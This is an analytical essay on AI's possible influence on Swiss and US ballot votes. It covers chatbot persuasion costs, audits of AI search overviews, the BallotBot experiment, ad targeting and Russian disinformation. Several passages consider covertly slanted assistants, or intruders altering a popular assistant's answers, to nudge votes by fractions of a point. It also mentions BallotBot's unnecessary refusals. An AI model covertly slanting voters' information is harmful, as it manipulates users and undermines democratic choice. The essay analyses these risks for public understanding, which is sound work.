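For every million votes cast, a shift of 2.5 points is 25,000 votes, which would cost $1.2 million to $1.9 million at $48 to $75 each. Roughly 3.3 million of Switzerland's about 5.6 million eligible voters voted on the civilian service law, so reversing the result would have cost $4 million to $6 million. Well-funded groups could afford that. The campaigns on the population cap, which was on the same ballot, declared budgets of 15.5 million francs, the highest for any federal vote since disclosure became compulsory.

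Even with enough money, the opponents would have needed conversations with half of all voters, at 20 conversations per additional supporter. When Chen and colleagues advertised their chatbot on Meta's platforms with the $1 offer, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. If every Swiss voter had seen the advertisement and responded at that rate, the result would have moved by about 0.04 points. A campaign could repeat the invitation or offer more money, but it would have to raise the response rate more than fiftyfold to reach half of all voters.

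Getting enough voters to talk with a chatbot is also difficult in smaller votes. In a town where 10,000 people vote, a 2.5-point shift is 250 votes and would cost $12,000 to $19,000. A local business could pay that, but it would still have to get half the town's voters to talk with its chatbot.

Chen and colleagues concluded that traditional methods are easier to scale up, which is probably right, though their main estimates do not support this. They calculated that a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million Americans and win 21,000 votes. Advertising a chatbot to half of American adults on Meta could win 57,000, which they considered a possible upper limit because people respond more readily to a university than to other sponsors. Inviting every American on Prolific would add only 5,500. The YouTube figure is low because of the 1% assumption, and with the median expert's 14% it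 would be almost 300,000. A campaign could also buy more advertisements on television and elsewhere without asking anyone to opt in.

### The argument from limited attention

The response rate on Meta supports a broader sceptical case made in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Simon and Altay argue that AI lowers the cost of producing political messages but not of reaching voters. A message has to get voters' attention before it can persuade them, and during a campaign it competes with other political messages and entertainment. Simon and Altay call this "the main bottleneck". They add that most people rely on a few familiar news sources and have political loyalties that a new message rarely overcomes.

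Simon and Altay support the argument with research on ordinary campaigning. A review of 40 field experiments found that contact from campaigns had, on average, no effect on which candidates Americans chose in general elections. Another experiment showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. This evidence is strong for elections between well-known candidates but weaker for ballot measures, where advertising and mailed guides have moved results by one to three points. Simon and Altay acknowledge that AI-made content could have more influence where few other messages circulate, and obscure ballot measures often attract few.

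In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Simon accepts that AI systems can out-persuade skilled campaigners in experiments but still argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. The way chatbots persuade partly supports this. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues traced the chatbots' advantage to how quickly they can supply large amounts of information. After coaching, human experts could match a chatbot limited to human speed and message length. In the most recent experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, the typical participant typed 68 words and the chatbot typed 757. A voter who stops reading after two sentences would miss most of the information that makes the chatbot persuasive.

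People may also resent being contacted by a chatbot. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with had contacted them about an issue they cared about. Participants judged the contact more harshly when it came from an AI chatbot and when it used persuasion techniques. Reactions to real contact may differ, but the finding gives campaigns a reason to hide a chatbot's purpose or not use one.

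*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further, arguing that AI persuasion does not work outside experiments because campaigns and intelligence agencies have the technology but show no sign of succeeding with it. But modest success would be hard to see. If a chatbot reached 5% of voters and moved their votes by 10 points, and a third of that effect lasted, the result would change by less than 0.2 points, which no opinion poll could detect. The lack of visible effects is evidence against large shifts, but much weaker evidence against a small shift in a close vote.

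### More users, but who controls the answers?

The attention argument is weaker for the assistants that people already use. Simon and Altay cited a 2025 survey across 46 markets in which only 7% of people used AI for news, but this is a poor measure of exposure because someone can ask a chatbot to explain a ballot measure without thinking of the answer as news. Chen and colleagues cited an estimate that ChatGPT and five other chatbots had a total of 121 million daily users in March 2025, and use has grown since. Badouard (2026) noted in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »* that millions of French people were asking a chatbot questions every day by September 2026. Hendrix (2026) wrote in *How AI is reshaping election information ahead of the 2026 US midterms* that millions of people also use chatbots to find information about elections.

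Not all of these people belong in the formula. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday has not heard an argument about civilian service. Someone who asks about the law and gets a fair summary may learn something, but no campaign has reached that person. Wide chatbot use therefore does little to help a campaign that has to attract people to its own chatbot. It is much more useful to a company that runs a popular assistant, or to an intruder who can alter its answers, because the assistant already has an audience. Chen, Kalla and Le warn about such intruders.

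Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found an average shift of 1 point after eight weeks with a covertly slanted chatbot, which gives a rough idea of the effect if the influence stays in the background. That average already includes people who rarely or never raised the subject, so it doesn't need to be multiplied by the share who did. If half of all voters used such an assistant, the shift across the electorate would be at most half a point. It would probably be smaller, because the experimental chatbot argued against each person's existing view, whereas a campaign gains nothing from changing the minds of its own supporters. Half a point would not have reversed the civilian service law, though it could have decided the Swiss company tax reform that passed with 50.5%.

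The risk is greater when voters ask for advice directly. If a quarter of voters asked the same slanted assistant about a measure just before filling in their ballots, and its answers moved their votes by 10 points, the overall result would shift by 2.5 points. Ten points is still a generous assumption, and nobody knows how many Swiss voters ask such questions. But the assistant's owner would not have to advertise or pay anyone to take part, and rival campaigns might never learn about the slanted advice they needed to rebut.

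## AI answers as a source of voting information

An assistant's answers can influence a vote even if nobody has tampered with the assistant. The official booklet took several pages to explain the Swiss population cap, while someone who asks an assistant about it expects a few paragraphs. A short answer has to leave out most of the subject, and what it omits can favour one side.

One answer might describe crowded trains and rising rents, then explain that the initiative would keep the population below ten million. Another might mention the trains briefly and focus on the treaties with the European Union that could lapse. Both would be accurate, but the first would include the strongest part of the sponsors' case and leave out the main objections to it. Most Swiss voters, including many opponents of the cap, already agreed that population growth was a problem. People who voted No mostly told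 gfs.bern that the initiative was a bad solution, or that they feared for the economy or for relations with other countries.

An AI answer can favor one side of a vote for several reasons. The web pages it draws on may mostly take that side, or the model may have picked up a bias in training. The developer may also have introduced a bias. Researchers at the universities of Oxford and Potsdam found evidence that an instruction from Grok's developers inclines it against abortion, according to Swissinfo's *How Google’s AI-generated overviews shape Swiss democracy*. The user's wording may also affect the answer. Supporters called the population cap the "sustainability initiative" and opponents called it the "chaos initiative", so voters asking the same question may have received different answers depending on which name they typed.

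### An audit of Google and Bing

In the nine weeks before the vote, the Swiss civil society organisation AlgorithmWatch CH and the University of Zurich's informatics department collected AI overviews about the population cap. An AI overview is an AI-written summary that a search engine places above its links. The researchers wrote 456 queries in Switzerland's four national languages and English, combining different names for the initiative with words such as "summary", "yes", "no" and "how to vote". A program entered the queries into Google and Bing twice a day from Zurich and Bern and saved each results page. Hertweck's *Restricted (Over)view* reports 192,976 searches, of which 47,728 returned an overview.

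The main results use more than 170,000 of these searches. The researchers dropped queries containing "termination initiative", a second name used by opponents, so that neither side's language would dominate. Google answered 43% of its remaining queries with an overview. Bing did so for about 80% of queries at first, but the rate fell almost to zero within days, possibly because Microsoft detected the program. Most of the Bing data therefore comes from the first eight days.

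The overviews contained about 940,000 citations, or roughly 20 each, but these linked to fewer than 14,000 different web pages, and 78 pages received more than half of the citations. A voter who tries several queries may therefore feel well informed while repeatedly seeing summaries of the same few dozen pages. Getting its arguments onto one of those pages could help a campaign as much as a good deal of advertising.

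Seven people read 638 of the most-cited pages, which accounted for 82% of the citations, and recorded where each page stood on the initiative. When two people independently labelled the same page and agreed on its subject, they chose the same position 83% of the time. Swissinfo reported that about a third of the sources, mainly news articles and government websites, were balanced, and that more sources were critical of the initiative than supportive.

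The surplus of critical sources may reflect what was available online rather than bias in the search engines. The government, almost every party, and the main employers' and trade union federations opposed the cap, so there were presumably more critical pages to find. A search engine that reflects what is online will tend to favour the side with more organisations behind it, whereas the official booklet gives each side equal space. Both approaches are neutral in a sense, but they would give very different results on a measure that a whole industry opposes and only a small committee supports.

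The sources also differed between Google and Bing, and between languages. *Popular Votes and Algorithms in Switzerland*, a white paper on Google results before the climate law vote of June 2023, warned that such differences could create inequalities between regions. Voters in Geneva and Zurich who search in different languages may see different information about the question they are both voting on.

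### From cited pages to votes

The sources cited in an AI overview do not show which way its text leans, according to AlgorithmWatch CH, as reported by Swissinfo. An overview may cite a critical article only for a date or a population figure. It may also misreport its sources. States United's *AI and Elections* describes an early 2026 study for the New York Times, which found that Google's AI overviews often cited sources that did not support their claims, with error rates of 37% to 56% depending on the model. The study covered general questions rather than votes.

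Feinheit, a Zurich advertising agency, separately tested AI answers about the population cap, and its results suggest that sources and answers can lean in opposite directions. It found that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini gave more prominence to arguments against the initiative, whereas Google's AI overviews were "on the side of the initiative's supporters". Hertweck's impression is that overviews usually list arguments for both sides but sometimes explain one side at greater length, though her team had not yet measured how balanced the texts were when she spoke to Swissinfo.

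The 43% figure applies to the queries that the researchers wrote, not to the searches that voters made. The team used Google Trends to check that people did search for such terms, but the program entered each query equally often, regardless of how many people searched for it.

The audit's main limitation is that it involved no voters, so it cannot show whether an overview changed anyone's vote. Overviews also probably had less influence than usual on the population cap vote, because so many voters had decided from the start. Researchers at the universities of Maryland and Washington found that AI overviews are particularly persuasive for people who know little about a topic or trust AI more. Such people would matter more on a measure like the right to cash, which more voters found hard to understand and decided on late. To test whether overviews affect votes, researchers could randomly show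 people either an AI overview or an ordinary list of links about such a measure, and later ask how they voted.

### How many voters see AI answers

Swiss voters still report using traditional sources most. In gfs.bern's survey after the June vote, the most used were the official booklet (85%) and newspaper articles (80%), while 71% of voters used news websites. Social media use was 42%, up from 32% at the March 2024 pensions vote, which also had a high turnout. The survey did not ask about AI, so someone who had read an AI summary of news articles on Google might have ticked "news websites" or nothing. *Künstliche Intelligenz und (Un-)Sichtbarkeit des Journalismus* (Vogler, Udris et al., 2025) reports that younger people in particular are increasingly using chatbots for news.

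The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 U.S. adults in October 2026 and found that 8% were using chatbots to find information about the coming elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The share was 11% among people under 50 and 4% among older people (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Of these users, 76% wanted to know candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for.

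More people had expected to use chatbots. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, by caucusai, found that 15% of 1,892 registered voters polled in May 2026 planned to seek political information from chatbots. Some of the gap may come from comparing registered voters with all adults, and some from people not following through on their plans.

Far more people see AI overviews than choose to consult AI, because the overviews appear above their search results. States United cites a figure that 60% of American adults say they read them. Many read no further, and *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) reports that people who saw a summary clicked on links to other websites less often than people who did not. The Swiss Federal Chancellery has warned that public authorities are losing direct contact with citizens as a result.

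These figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of an unintended slant. If 8% of voters asked a chatbot about a ballot measure and the answers all leaned the same way, moving those voters' votes by 10 points, the result would shift by 0.8 points. If 60% of voters read an overview that moved their votes by 1 point, the result would shift by 0.6 points. The 10 points and the 1 point are guesses, and the first is high, since a slight, unintended slant is not an attempt to persuade. Shifts of this size would matter only in very close votes, but no rival campaign would be working to offset them.

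The companies can also quickly change what voters see. When States United tested voters' questions in early 2026, Google's written summaries mentioned the state's official election website in 56% of cases. Around 2 February, Google largely stopped writing summaries for these questions and returned only links. Spot checks suggested it still wrote them on other subjects. Ten weeks later in Switzerland, Google wrote summaries for almost half of the test queries about a ballot measure. The questions and countries were different, but in both places Google alone decided whether voters saw a summary.

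### A chatbot built on the official guide

AI can also help people understand what they are voting on. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, reports an experiment with 1,463 California voters before the November 2024 election. The researchers registered their plan in advance and surveyed people in mid-October, about a week later, and after election day. They assigned each participant to one of three propositions: raising the minimum wage, letting cities extend rent control, or increasing penalties for certain drug and theft crimes.

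Half of the participants received the relevant part of the official voter guide as a web page. The other half received BallotBot, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and was designed to answer only from the guide. It searched the guide for relevant passages before each reply (retrieval-augmented generation). Both groups therefore had the same information, and the experiment tested whether a conversation was a better way to access it.

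In the first survey, participants answered five factual questions with their source open and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Answers to "basic" questions were at the beginning of the guide, and answers to "in-depth" questions were further on.

| Outcome | With the official guide | Difference with BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions answered correctly | 82% | None detected |
| In-depth questions answered correctly | 76% | 14 points higher |
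| Highly certain of a wrong answer (in-depth questions) | 25% | 14 points lower |
| Opened information on another proposition | 7% | 5 points higher |
| Questions answered correctly a week later, without the source | 66% | None detected |
| Said they had voted on the proposition | 85% | None detected |

The gain on in-depth questions is large, but it partly measures how well the chatbot could look things up. In about a third of their messages to BallotBot, participants just pasted in the quiz question. Looking up answers is still useful to someone with a specific question while filling out a ballot.

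Ash and colleagues also emphasise that BallotBot roughly halved overconfidence, meaning how often people were sure of a wrong answer. But it reduced wrong answers by almost exactly the same amount, so participants may simply have made fewer mistakes to be overconfident about. The evidence that BallotBot made people more curious is mixed. BallotBot users spent 80% longer looking for answers to questions they had written themselves, but were no more likely to find them. The increase in people who looked up a second proposition is more convincing, because nobody paid them to do so.

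A week later, when participants had to answer from memory, the advantage in knowledge had disappeared. Only about one in seven had reopened the guide or the chatbot in the meantime. The fading of this advantage matters less for people who vote by post, since they can consult a chatbot while they fill in the ballot. But it suggests that a conversation early in the campaign would have little lasting effect on what voters know.

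The BallotBot experiment is compatible with no effect on vote choice, but also with an effect as large as that of some chatbots told to persuade. BallotBot users were 1 percentage point more likely to vote Yes on the minimum wage and 9 points more likely on each of rent control and criminal penalties. None of these differences was statistically significant, but only 218 to 262 people reported a vote on each proposition. A weighted average of the three differences is about 6 points towards Yes, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 point towards No to 13 points towards Yes.

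BallotBot could shift voters towards Yes without being biased. Unsure voters tend to reject proposals, so anything that helps people understand a measure might raise its support. The chatbot may also have presented the supporters' arguments more attractively than the guide did. The published results cannot separate these explanations.

The participants were not typical of California's electorate either. Their average age was 38, and 54% were Democrats while 17% were Republicans. They took part for pay through Prolific, and more than a third had dropped out by the third survey. Older voters, who use chatbots less, might have gained less from the format or found it harder to use.

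### Official booklets and citizens' panels

Official guides already reach most voters. In Switzerland, readers of the official booklet reported using it more intensively than users of any other source. In California, 89% of participants in the BallotBot experiment said they had received the state's guide, which ran to 144 pages in 2024. Of those, 54% usually or always read it and 29% read only a few pages. Only 44% found it clear, so a tool that answers questions about it could be useful to many voters.

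A booklet can be widely used without changing many minds. Most people who read the June booklet had probably decided on the population cap before it arrived. They may have used it to check the details or find reasons for their choice. The booklet had more chance to influence the vote on the civilian service law, because more voters decided late on it.

Official information can also be wrong. Before a February 2016 vote on the taxation of married couples, the Swiss government told voters that the existing system disadvantaged about 80,000 two-earner couples. The correct figure was about 454,000. The initiative lost with 49.2% in favour, and in 2019 the Federal Supreme Court annulled the result because the government had misinformed voters. The court could do this partly because everyone had received the same printed text. AI answers vary between users, and often only the company has a record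 of them. A similar error in an assistant's answers could affect a vote without leaving evidence that a court could examine.

Oregon has experimented with a source of voting information that is independent of both the government and the campaigns. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, which became an official part of elections in 2010, about two dozen randomly selected voters spend several days questioning both campaigns and outside experts about one measure. They then write a one-page statement of the main facts and the arguments on each side, which the state prints in the official voters' pamphlet.

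One of the first panels studied Measure 73, which set longer minimum sentences for some repeat sex offenders and jail terms for repeat drunk drivers. Of the panel's 24 members, 21 opposed the measure. In an online experiment by John Gastil and colleagues, voters who read the panel's statement knew more about the measure and were less likely to support it (*Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review*, 2018). A telephone survey gave more mixed results, and Measure 73 passed with 57% of the vote. Later surveys found that only about half of Oregon's voters had heard of the reviews.

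The statement showed how many panel members were on each side, so voters probably used it partly as a cue. Following that cue may be reasonable, because the panel had no stake in the outcome and had heard both campaigns. An endorsement from an unfamiliar committee offers neither assurance. But a panel takes days to study one measure, and California had 14 on its ballot in November 2026. An AI assistant can answer questions about all of them at any hour. If it drew on the official guide and, where one existed, a citizens' statement, voters could ask questions about a text that people had already checked in public.

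### Testing whether an assistant is neutral

Accuracy is the easiest quality to test, but an accurate answer can still leave out information voters need. In late 2025, States United found errors in 7% of Google's answers to voters' questions and 8% of ChatGPT's. By early 2026, it found none. Yet when it asked ChatGPT who was running for governor, 89% of the answers left out at least one candidate. An answer about a ballot measure could likewise be accurate but omit the strongest argument for one side.

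Testers need a list of what a complete answer should include. In Switzerland, they could take it from the official voter booklet, where each side chooses its own arguments. California's guide also prints arguments for and against, but nobody may have submitted an argument against an obscure measure. The testers would then have to write the missing argument themselves, and voters are most likely to depend on an AI answer for measures like these.

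| A neutral assistant | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Draws on the text of the measure and material from both sides | Record its sources for a fixed set of questions, and check that each one supports the claim beside it |
| Gives both sides' main arguments similar care | Compare its answers with the arguments in the official guide, counting omissions and the space each side gets |
| Gives the same facts however the user phrases the question | Ask in matched pairs, using each side's name for the measure, and repeat the test in every official language |
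| Admits what it does not know and points to an official source | Ask questions that the available documents do not answer |
| Helps users apply their own values when they ask how to vote | Describe voters with opposing values, and check that it applies the same reasoning to each |

BallotBot would have done well on the fourth test, since it responded to about 11% of messages by saying it could not find the requested information. Some of that information may have been in the guide, however, so testers should also count unnecessary refusals, which can reduce a chatbot's mistakes but make it less helpful.

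None of these tests measures the effect on votes. To measure it, researchers would have to assign people at random to the assistant or to the official guide, as Ash and colleagues did, and compare how they voted. Even a neutral assistant might change some votes, because people may change their minds when they understand a measure better. A consistent difference from the official guide would be a reason to examine the answers more closely. So would a tendency to favour one party's proposals across many measures, which would be harder to explain by better understanding alone.

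Such an experiment would need about 20,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference on an evenly divided measure. Ash and colleagues could analyse the votes of 720 people on the three propositions. Asking participants beforehand how they intended to vote would reduce the number needed. An experiment on this scale is feasible for a national vote but too expensive for most local ones.

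Tests also go out of date quickly. Google changed the format of its answers while States United was collecting data, and AlgorithmWatch CH had to repair its program several times when Google changed its results pages. A certificate issued in spring would be weak evidence about the answers voters received in November. The text tests are cheap enough to repeat every few days during a campaign, as long as search engines and AI companies do not block the people running them.

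## Targeted ads, fake accounts and foreign campaigns in recent votes

Unlike AI answers, advertisements, fake accounts and foreign propaganda also reach people who haven't asked a question. Recent Swiss campaigns have included all three. Outsiders can count much of this activity, such as the advertisements a party bought or the articles a state-funded website published. Its effect on votes is much harder to establish, because the ballot is secret and the people who see a message usually differ in other ways from those who don't.

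### Who saw which advertisements

Microtargeting means showing different political messages to narrowly chosen groups. The worry is that a campaign could tell tenants one thing about a measure and landlords another without anyone seeing both messages and objecting.

Capozzi (2025), in *The Direct Democracy Paradox*, studied Swiss political ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both platforms, keeps a public library of political ads that lists each ad's approximate cost, number of views, and the age and gender of the people who saw it. A keyword search in German, French and Italian found about 40,000 ads from January 2021 to September 2025. Capozzi kept the 34,559 whose views came mostly from people in Switzerland. These ads cost about 4.5 million francs and received an estimated 560 million views.

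That is about 100 views per eligible voter, spread over almost five years that included a parliamentary election. The ads cost less than a third of the budgets that campaigns declared for the population cap alone in 2026. Advertising on these two platforms seems to have been a modest part of Swiss campaigning, although the keywords may have missed some ads.

The parties' advertisements reached different audiences. The odds that a viewer was male were 36% higher for the Swiss People's Party's advertisements than for other advertisers', so if half of the others' viewers were men, about 58% of the People's Party's would be. For the Greens, the odds that a viewer was female were 27% higher. The People's Party also reached an older audience, while the Greens were the only party to reach many people under 25.

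Audiences also varied by region. In the French-speaking cantons, the Social Democrats' advertisements reached men and women about equally and reached many people over 45. In Italian-speaking Ticino, they reached clearly more women than men, and mostly people under 25.

We can't tell whether the parties chose these audiences. Meta's software also affects who sees an advertisement, and Capozzi could not separate its effect from the campaigns' targeting. If older men respond more often to the People's Party, the software may show them more of its advertisements even when the party asked for a general audience. The library also leaves out the interests and online behaviour that advertisers can use to select people, so a campaign that showed one message to anxious tenants and another to landlords could look the same in these data as one that showed both to everyone.

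Even precise targeting might not make each message much more persuasive. In the large British experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal data added only 0.4 points to a chatbot's effect. Targeting could still help a campaign avoid paying to reach people who won't vote. Golder, Keller and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Analyse VOX Juin 2026*, the French edition of gfs.bern's June survey, that turnout was 77% among people aged 70 or over and 49% among those under 30. An ad shown to someone in the older group was therefore more likely to reach a person who voted.

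### Why the advertising data can't show changed votes

Capozzi also compared advertising with the results of the 42 national votes in the period. Advertising rose in all three languages in the 30 days before a vote. OpenAI's GPT-4o model classified the 9,118 advertisements from those weeks with at least ten words by which vote each concerned, if any, and which side it took. A manual check of 100 classifications found no errors.

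Measures with relatively more Yes advertising passed more often. The rank correlation was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, but judging from the published statistics, it is based on only about 27 votes. Measures that passed had significantly more views of Yes ads than those that failed. Failed measures tended to have more views of No ads, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

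Capozzi calls the correlation moderate when reporting it and strong when interpreting it. "Moderate" is the better description, and the correlation doesn't show that the advertisements changed the results. Capozzi acknowledges that a popular proposal can attract more money and would have passed without it. This would make advertising look more effective than it is. In California, sponsors spent more when early polls were close, which made their money look less effective than it was. Nobody has measured which of these biases was larger in the Swiss votes.

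The kind of measure on the ballot could also explain the pattern. The 42 votes include popular initiatives, which usually fail, and laws from parliament, which usually survive. If large parties advertise more for a law they have just passed than a small committee can for its initiative, Yes advertising and Yes results will be correlated even if no advertisement persuades anyone. To account for this, Jaquet and colleagues adjusted for party support in their analysis of newspaper data, and found that the remaining effect of advertising was small.

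View counts are also a weak measure of exposure. The library counts repeated views by one person separately, so ten thousand views could be ten thousand people who scrolled past an ad once or a thousand who saw it ten times. It gives the totals only as ranges, so Capozzi had to use the midpoints. None of these records shows whether or how anyone voted.

Capozzi found some evidence that parties avoided each other's subjects, though in the 2023 parliamentary election rather than in popular votes. The People's Party advertised on immigration and security, while the Social Democrats and the Greens concentrated on subjects such as climate and pensions. A statistical model using only topic, age and gender data could usually distinguish the parties. Given one advertisement from the People's Party and one from another party, it correctly picked out the People's Party's about 87% of the time. Popular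 votes limit this avoidance somewhat, because everyone has to campaign on the same proposal, but each side can still choose which of the proposal's consequences to mention.

### Bots and deepfakes in June 2026

Graber (2026) reported in *Bot-Einsatz bei der Abstimmung zur 10-Millionen-Schweiz* that comments, deepfakes and hate messages flooded opponents of the initiative during the campaign over the population cap, and that the authorities suspect right-wing extremists of running these online campaigns. The article describes the use of bots (accounts run by software) as massive.

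The government also recorded isolated state-sponsored influence operations during the same campaign, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today* (2026). An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway a public debate, often by a foreign state or with its source hidden. This report is separate from the one about right-wing extremists, and together they do not show that a foreign government ran the bots. The authorities suspect extremists ran them but have not identified the operators.

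Knowing who ran the accounts would not show how many voters saw their posts either. Software can post thousands of comments that hardly anyone reads, and a single deepfake can reach many people if real users share it. The bots may also have replied mostly to people who had already taken a side.

Hate messages probably work differently from ordinary persuasion. Abuse sent to an opponent of the initiative is unlikely to change that person's mind, but may make them stop speaking in public. If a local politician withdraws from the debate, voters no longer hear their arguments and perhaps lose a cue for how to vote. This could help the Yes side even if no undecided voter ever saw a bot's messages. To measure this effect, researchers would have to find out who stayed silent and what they would have said.

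The initiative lost with 45.2% in favour. According to IamExpat, 1,808,916 people voted No and 1,492,603 voted Yes, so about 158,000 No voters would have had to switch to give the initiative a popular majority. If the online campaign aimed to get the initiative passed, it failed. It may still have raised or lowered the Yes share slightly, since nobody knows what that share would have been without the campaign.

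The survey after the vote can't show whether online campaigns influenced voters. Golder and colleagues found that support was higher among people who distrusted the media, the European Union and the Federal Council, and among those attached to tradition and national belonging. We would expect this if people voted according to long-held attitudes, but online campaigns that deepened existing distrust would produce much the same pattern. Voters also usually can't tell whether a comment came from a bot.

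### Russia and the neutrality initiative

The neutrality initiative was a more obvious target for a foreign government. It would have added to the constitution a broad ban on sanctions against states involved in armed conflicts, except where Switzerland had obligations to the United Nations. Supporters started it because Switzerland had adopted the European Union's sanctions after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

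Russia conducted much of its campaign openly. In July the Russian embassy in Bern said that Switzerland was no longer neutral, citing Swiss sanctions, exercises with NATO and looser rules on arms exports, according to World Radio Switzerland's *Russia says Switzerland is not neutral*. On 31 July Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokesperson, used a long Telegram post to urge voters to approve the initiative, World Radio Switzerland reported in *Russia gets involved with upcoming neutrality vote*.

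In August the Swiss intelligence service warned of a targeted Russian campaign that combined diplomatic interference, factual errors and propaganda (World Radio Switzerland, *Russia spreads lies hoping to sway vote*). One false story on Telegram claimed that a Swiss drone had killed Russian children. On the day of the vote, von Wyl (2026) reported in *Swiss democracy in the crosshairs of Russian propaganda* that, according to the Swiss authorities, there had been covert operations as well as open interference.

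The German-language website of RT, a Russian state-funded broadcaster, published several articles sympathetic to the initiative. Some appeared under the name Hans-Ueli Läppli, but no journalist of that name can be identified, according to Le News (2026). Swiss readers may recognise the surname from Theophil Läppli, a naive soldier played by the comedian Alfred Rasser. A commentary published under the name on 4 August presented the vote as a choice between letting neutrality erode and enshrining it in the constitution. Another article under the name recommended more campaigning on X, TikTok and Instagram.

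The role of AI in this is easy to overstate. Ulrich Schmid, a professor of Eastern European studies, wrote in the University of St.Gallen's *Russian propaganda is also targeting Switzerland* (2026) that RT floods the news market with AI-generated content. He describes Läppli as fictional but does not say that AI wrote the commentary of 4 August. A human writer can invent a Swiss name, and Zakharova needed no AI to post on Telegram. AI mainly lets a publisher produce more articles and versions of a story for the same money.

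RT had already used the Läppli name before the Swiss vote of 8 March 2026 on cutting the public broadcasting fee. It accused the public broadcaster of manipulating the population and illustrated an article with a screenshot of the broadcaster's website, doctored to show an advertisement that had never appeared there, according to Swissinfo's *Russian state broadcaster accuses Swiss public broadcaster SRF of manipulation*. After Swiss newspapers reported this, RT published another article, this time recommending a No to the cut.

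Sylvia Sasse, who researches Russian disinformation at the University of Zurich, thinks RT may have realised that its support was hurting the initiative and switched sides to harm the opponents. She adds that RT typically publishes several narratives at once and watches which one works. This approach is easier when text takes little effort to produce. Publishing conflicting narratives also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether RT succeeded. Voters rejected the cut, which was a failure judged by RT's first articles but a success judged by its last one.

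Federal authorities say Russian disinformation activity, measured by output, rose by about a quarter in 2025. Schmid expected the efforts before the neutrality vote to have little effect, but he sees them as part of a longer strategy of destabilisation and thinks Switzerland should take them seriously. According to Swissinfo, experts disagree about how effective such disinformation is, and consider growing mistrust of the authorities and media more likely than changed political opinions. A campaign that slowly weakened trust could affect later votes on unrelated subjects.

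Before the September vote, the State Secretariat for Security Policy said there was no evidence yet that Russia had decisively influenced a Swiss popular vote. This is only partly reassuring, because a campaign can shift votes without deciding the result. In a draft policy document, the same office warned that foreign influence operations can affect the results of elections and referendums.

### Did the interference backfire?

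Russia had recommended a yes vote, but the initiative won only 29.85%, according to the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA). Some observers think Russia's support made the defeat worse.

A month before the vote, Il Foglio's *The referendum in Switzerland on cooperation with NATO is an own goal* (2026) reported a view that Russia's intervention had swayed voters towards No. On voting day, Urs Bieri of gfs.bern commented on the interference in *Russia’s attempt to exert influence did not go down well*, an interview with Rigendinger (2026). Such an effect is plausible because voters can use an endorsement as a cue even when they dislike the endorser. Californians, for example, could treat the insurance industry's support for a measure as a reason to reject it. Similarly, a Swiss voter who knew little about sanctions law could have concluded that a proposal Moscow liked was probably bad for Switzerland.

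Swiss journalists also made that cue easy to find. Swissinfo noted that even a few Russian posts can reach a large audience through Swiss media and social networks. Swiss media reports normally named Russia as the source, so people who learned about the campaign from them also had a reason to distrust the propaganda.

But many of the people annoyed by the interference may already have planned to vote No. The polls also suggest that the initiative was losing before Russia's most visible interventions. In June, a poll by the newspaper group Tamedia found 34% in favour and 54% against, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Voters Set to Reject Stricter Neutrality, Early Poll Shows*. Tamedia's next poll, published on 19 August, found 62% against. Bloomberg's *Swiss to Reject Stricter Neutrality in Vote Russia Wants to Sway* gave the Yes share as 36%, while Reuters' *Swiss poll signals defeat for neutrality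 initiative* gave it as 32%.

The food security initiative was on the same ballot and offers a rough comparison, because Russia had no obvious interest in it.

| Poll or result (2026) | Neutrality: Yes | Neutrality: No | Food: Yes | Food: No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamedia, June | 34% | 54% | – | – |
| gfs.bern, 3–16 August | 42% | 54% | 47% | 49% |
| Tamedia, published 19 August | 32% or 36% | 62% | 31% | 65% |
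| Result, 27 September | 29.85% | 70.15% | 27.5% | 72.5% |

Between June and August, the No share in Tamedia's polls rose by eight points, while the Yes share changed by only two. The No side therefore gained about as much as the undecided share fell. If Russia's intervention had driven many supporters away, we would expect a larger drop in the Yes share.

According to gfs.bern's figures, support fell less for the neutrality initiative than for the food initiative between August and the vote. In Tamedia's figures, both lost a few points. Neither comparison shows the neutrality initiative losing more support than initiatives usually lose before a vote, so Russian influence isn't needed to explain these figures.

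The comparison is crude because opinion on the food initiative was less settled in August, so it had more room to fall. The June poll is also an imperfect baseline, because RT had been publishing articles under the Läppli name for months. And the pollsters' estimates of support for the food initiative differed by 16 points at almost the same time, so differences in their methods could easily hide a backfire effect of two or three points.

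The defeat also has a simpler explanation. Blunschi (2026) argued in *Der Ukraine-Krieg wird zum Stolperstein für die Neutralitätsinitiative*, an analysis published on 4 August, that the war in Ukraine had itself weakened the initiative. Anger over sanctions had led to its launch, but four years later the war was still going on. Il Foglio also noted that Swiss opinion had changed considerably in recent years and that people preferred to leave the government and parliament some flexibility on security. The government and parliament both opposed the initiative, and even many People's Party voters rejected it.

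Domestic campaigning makes Russia's effect even harder to isolate. Lercher (2026) reported in *Abstimmungswerbung mit NZZ-Artikel* that in September, millions of Swiss letterboxes received campaign advertising that reprinted an interview with the former diplomat Paul Widmer from the newspaper NZZ. Mailed guides changed votes in Oregon. The Swiss mailing may have had less effect because the subject was so familiar, but it reached many homes at about the time people were filling in their ballots.

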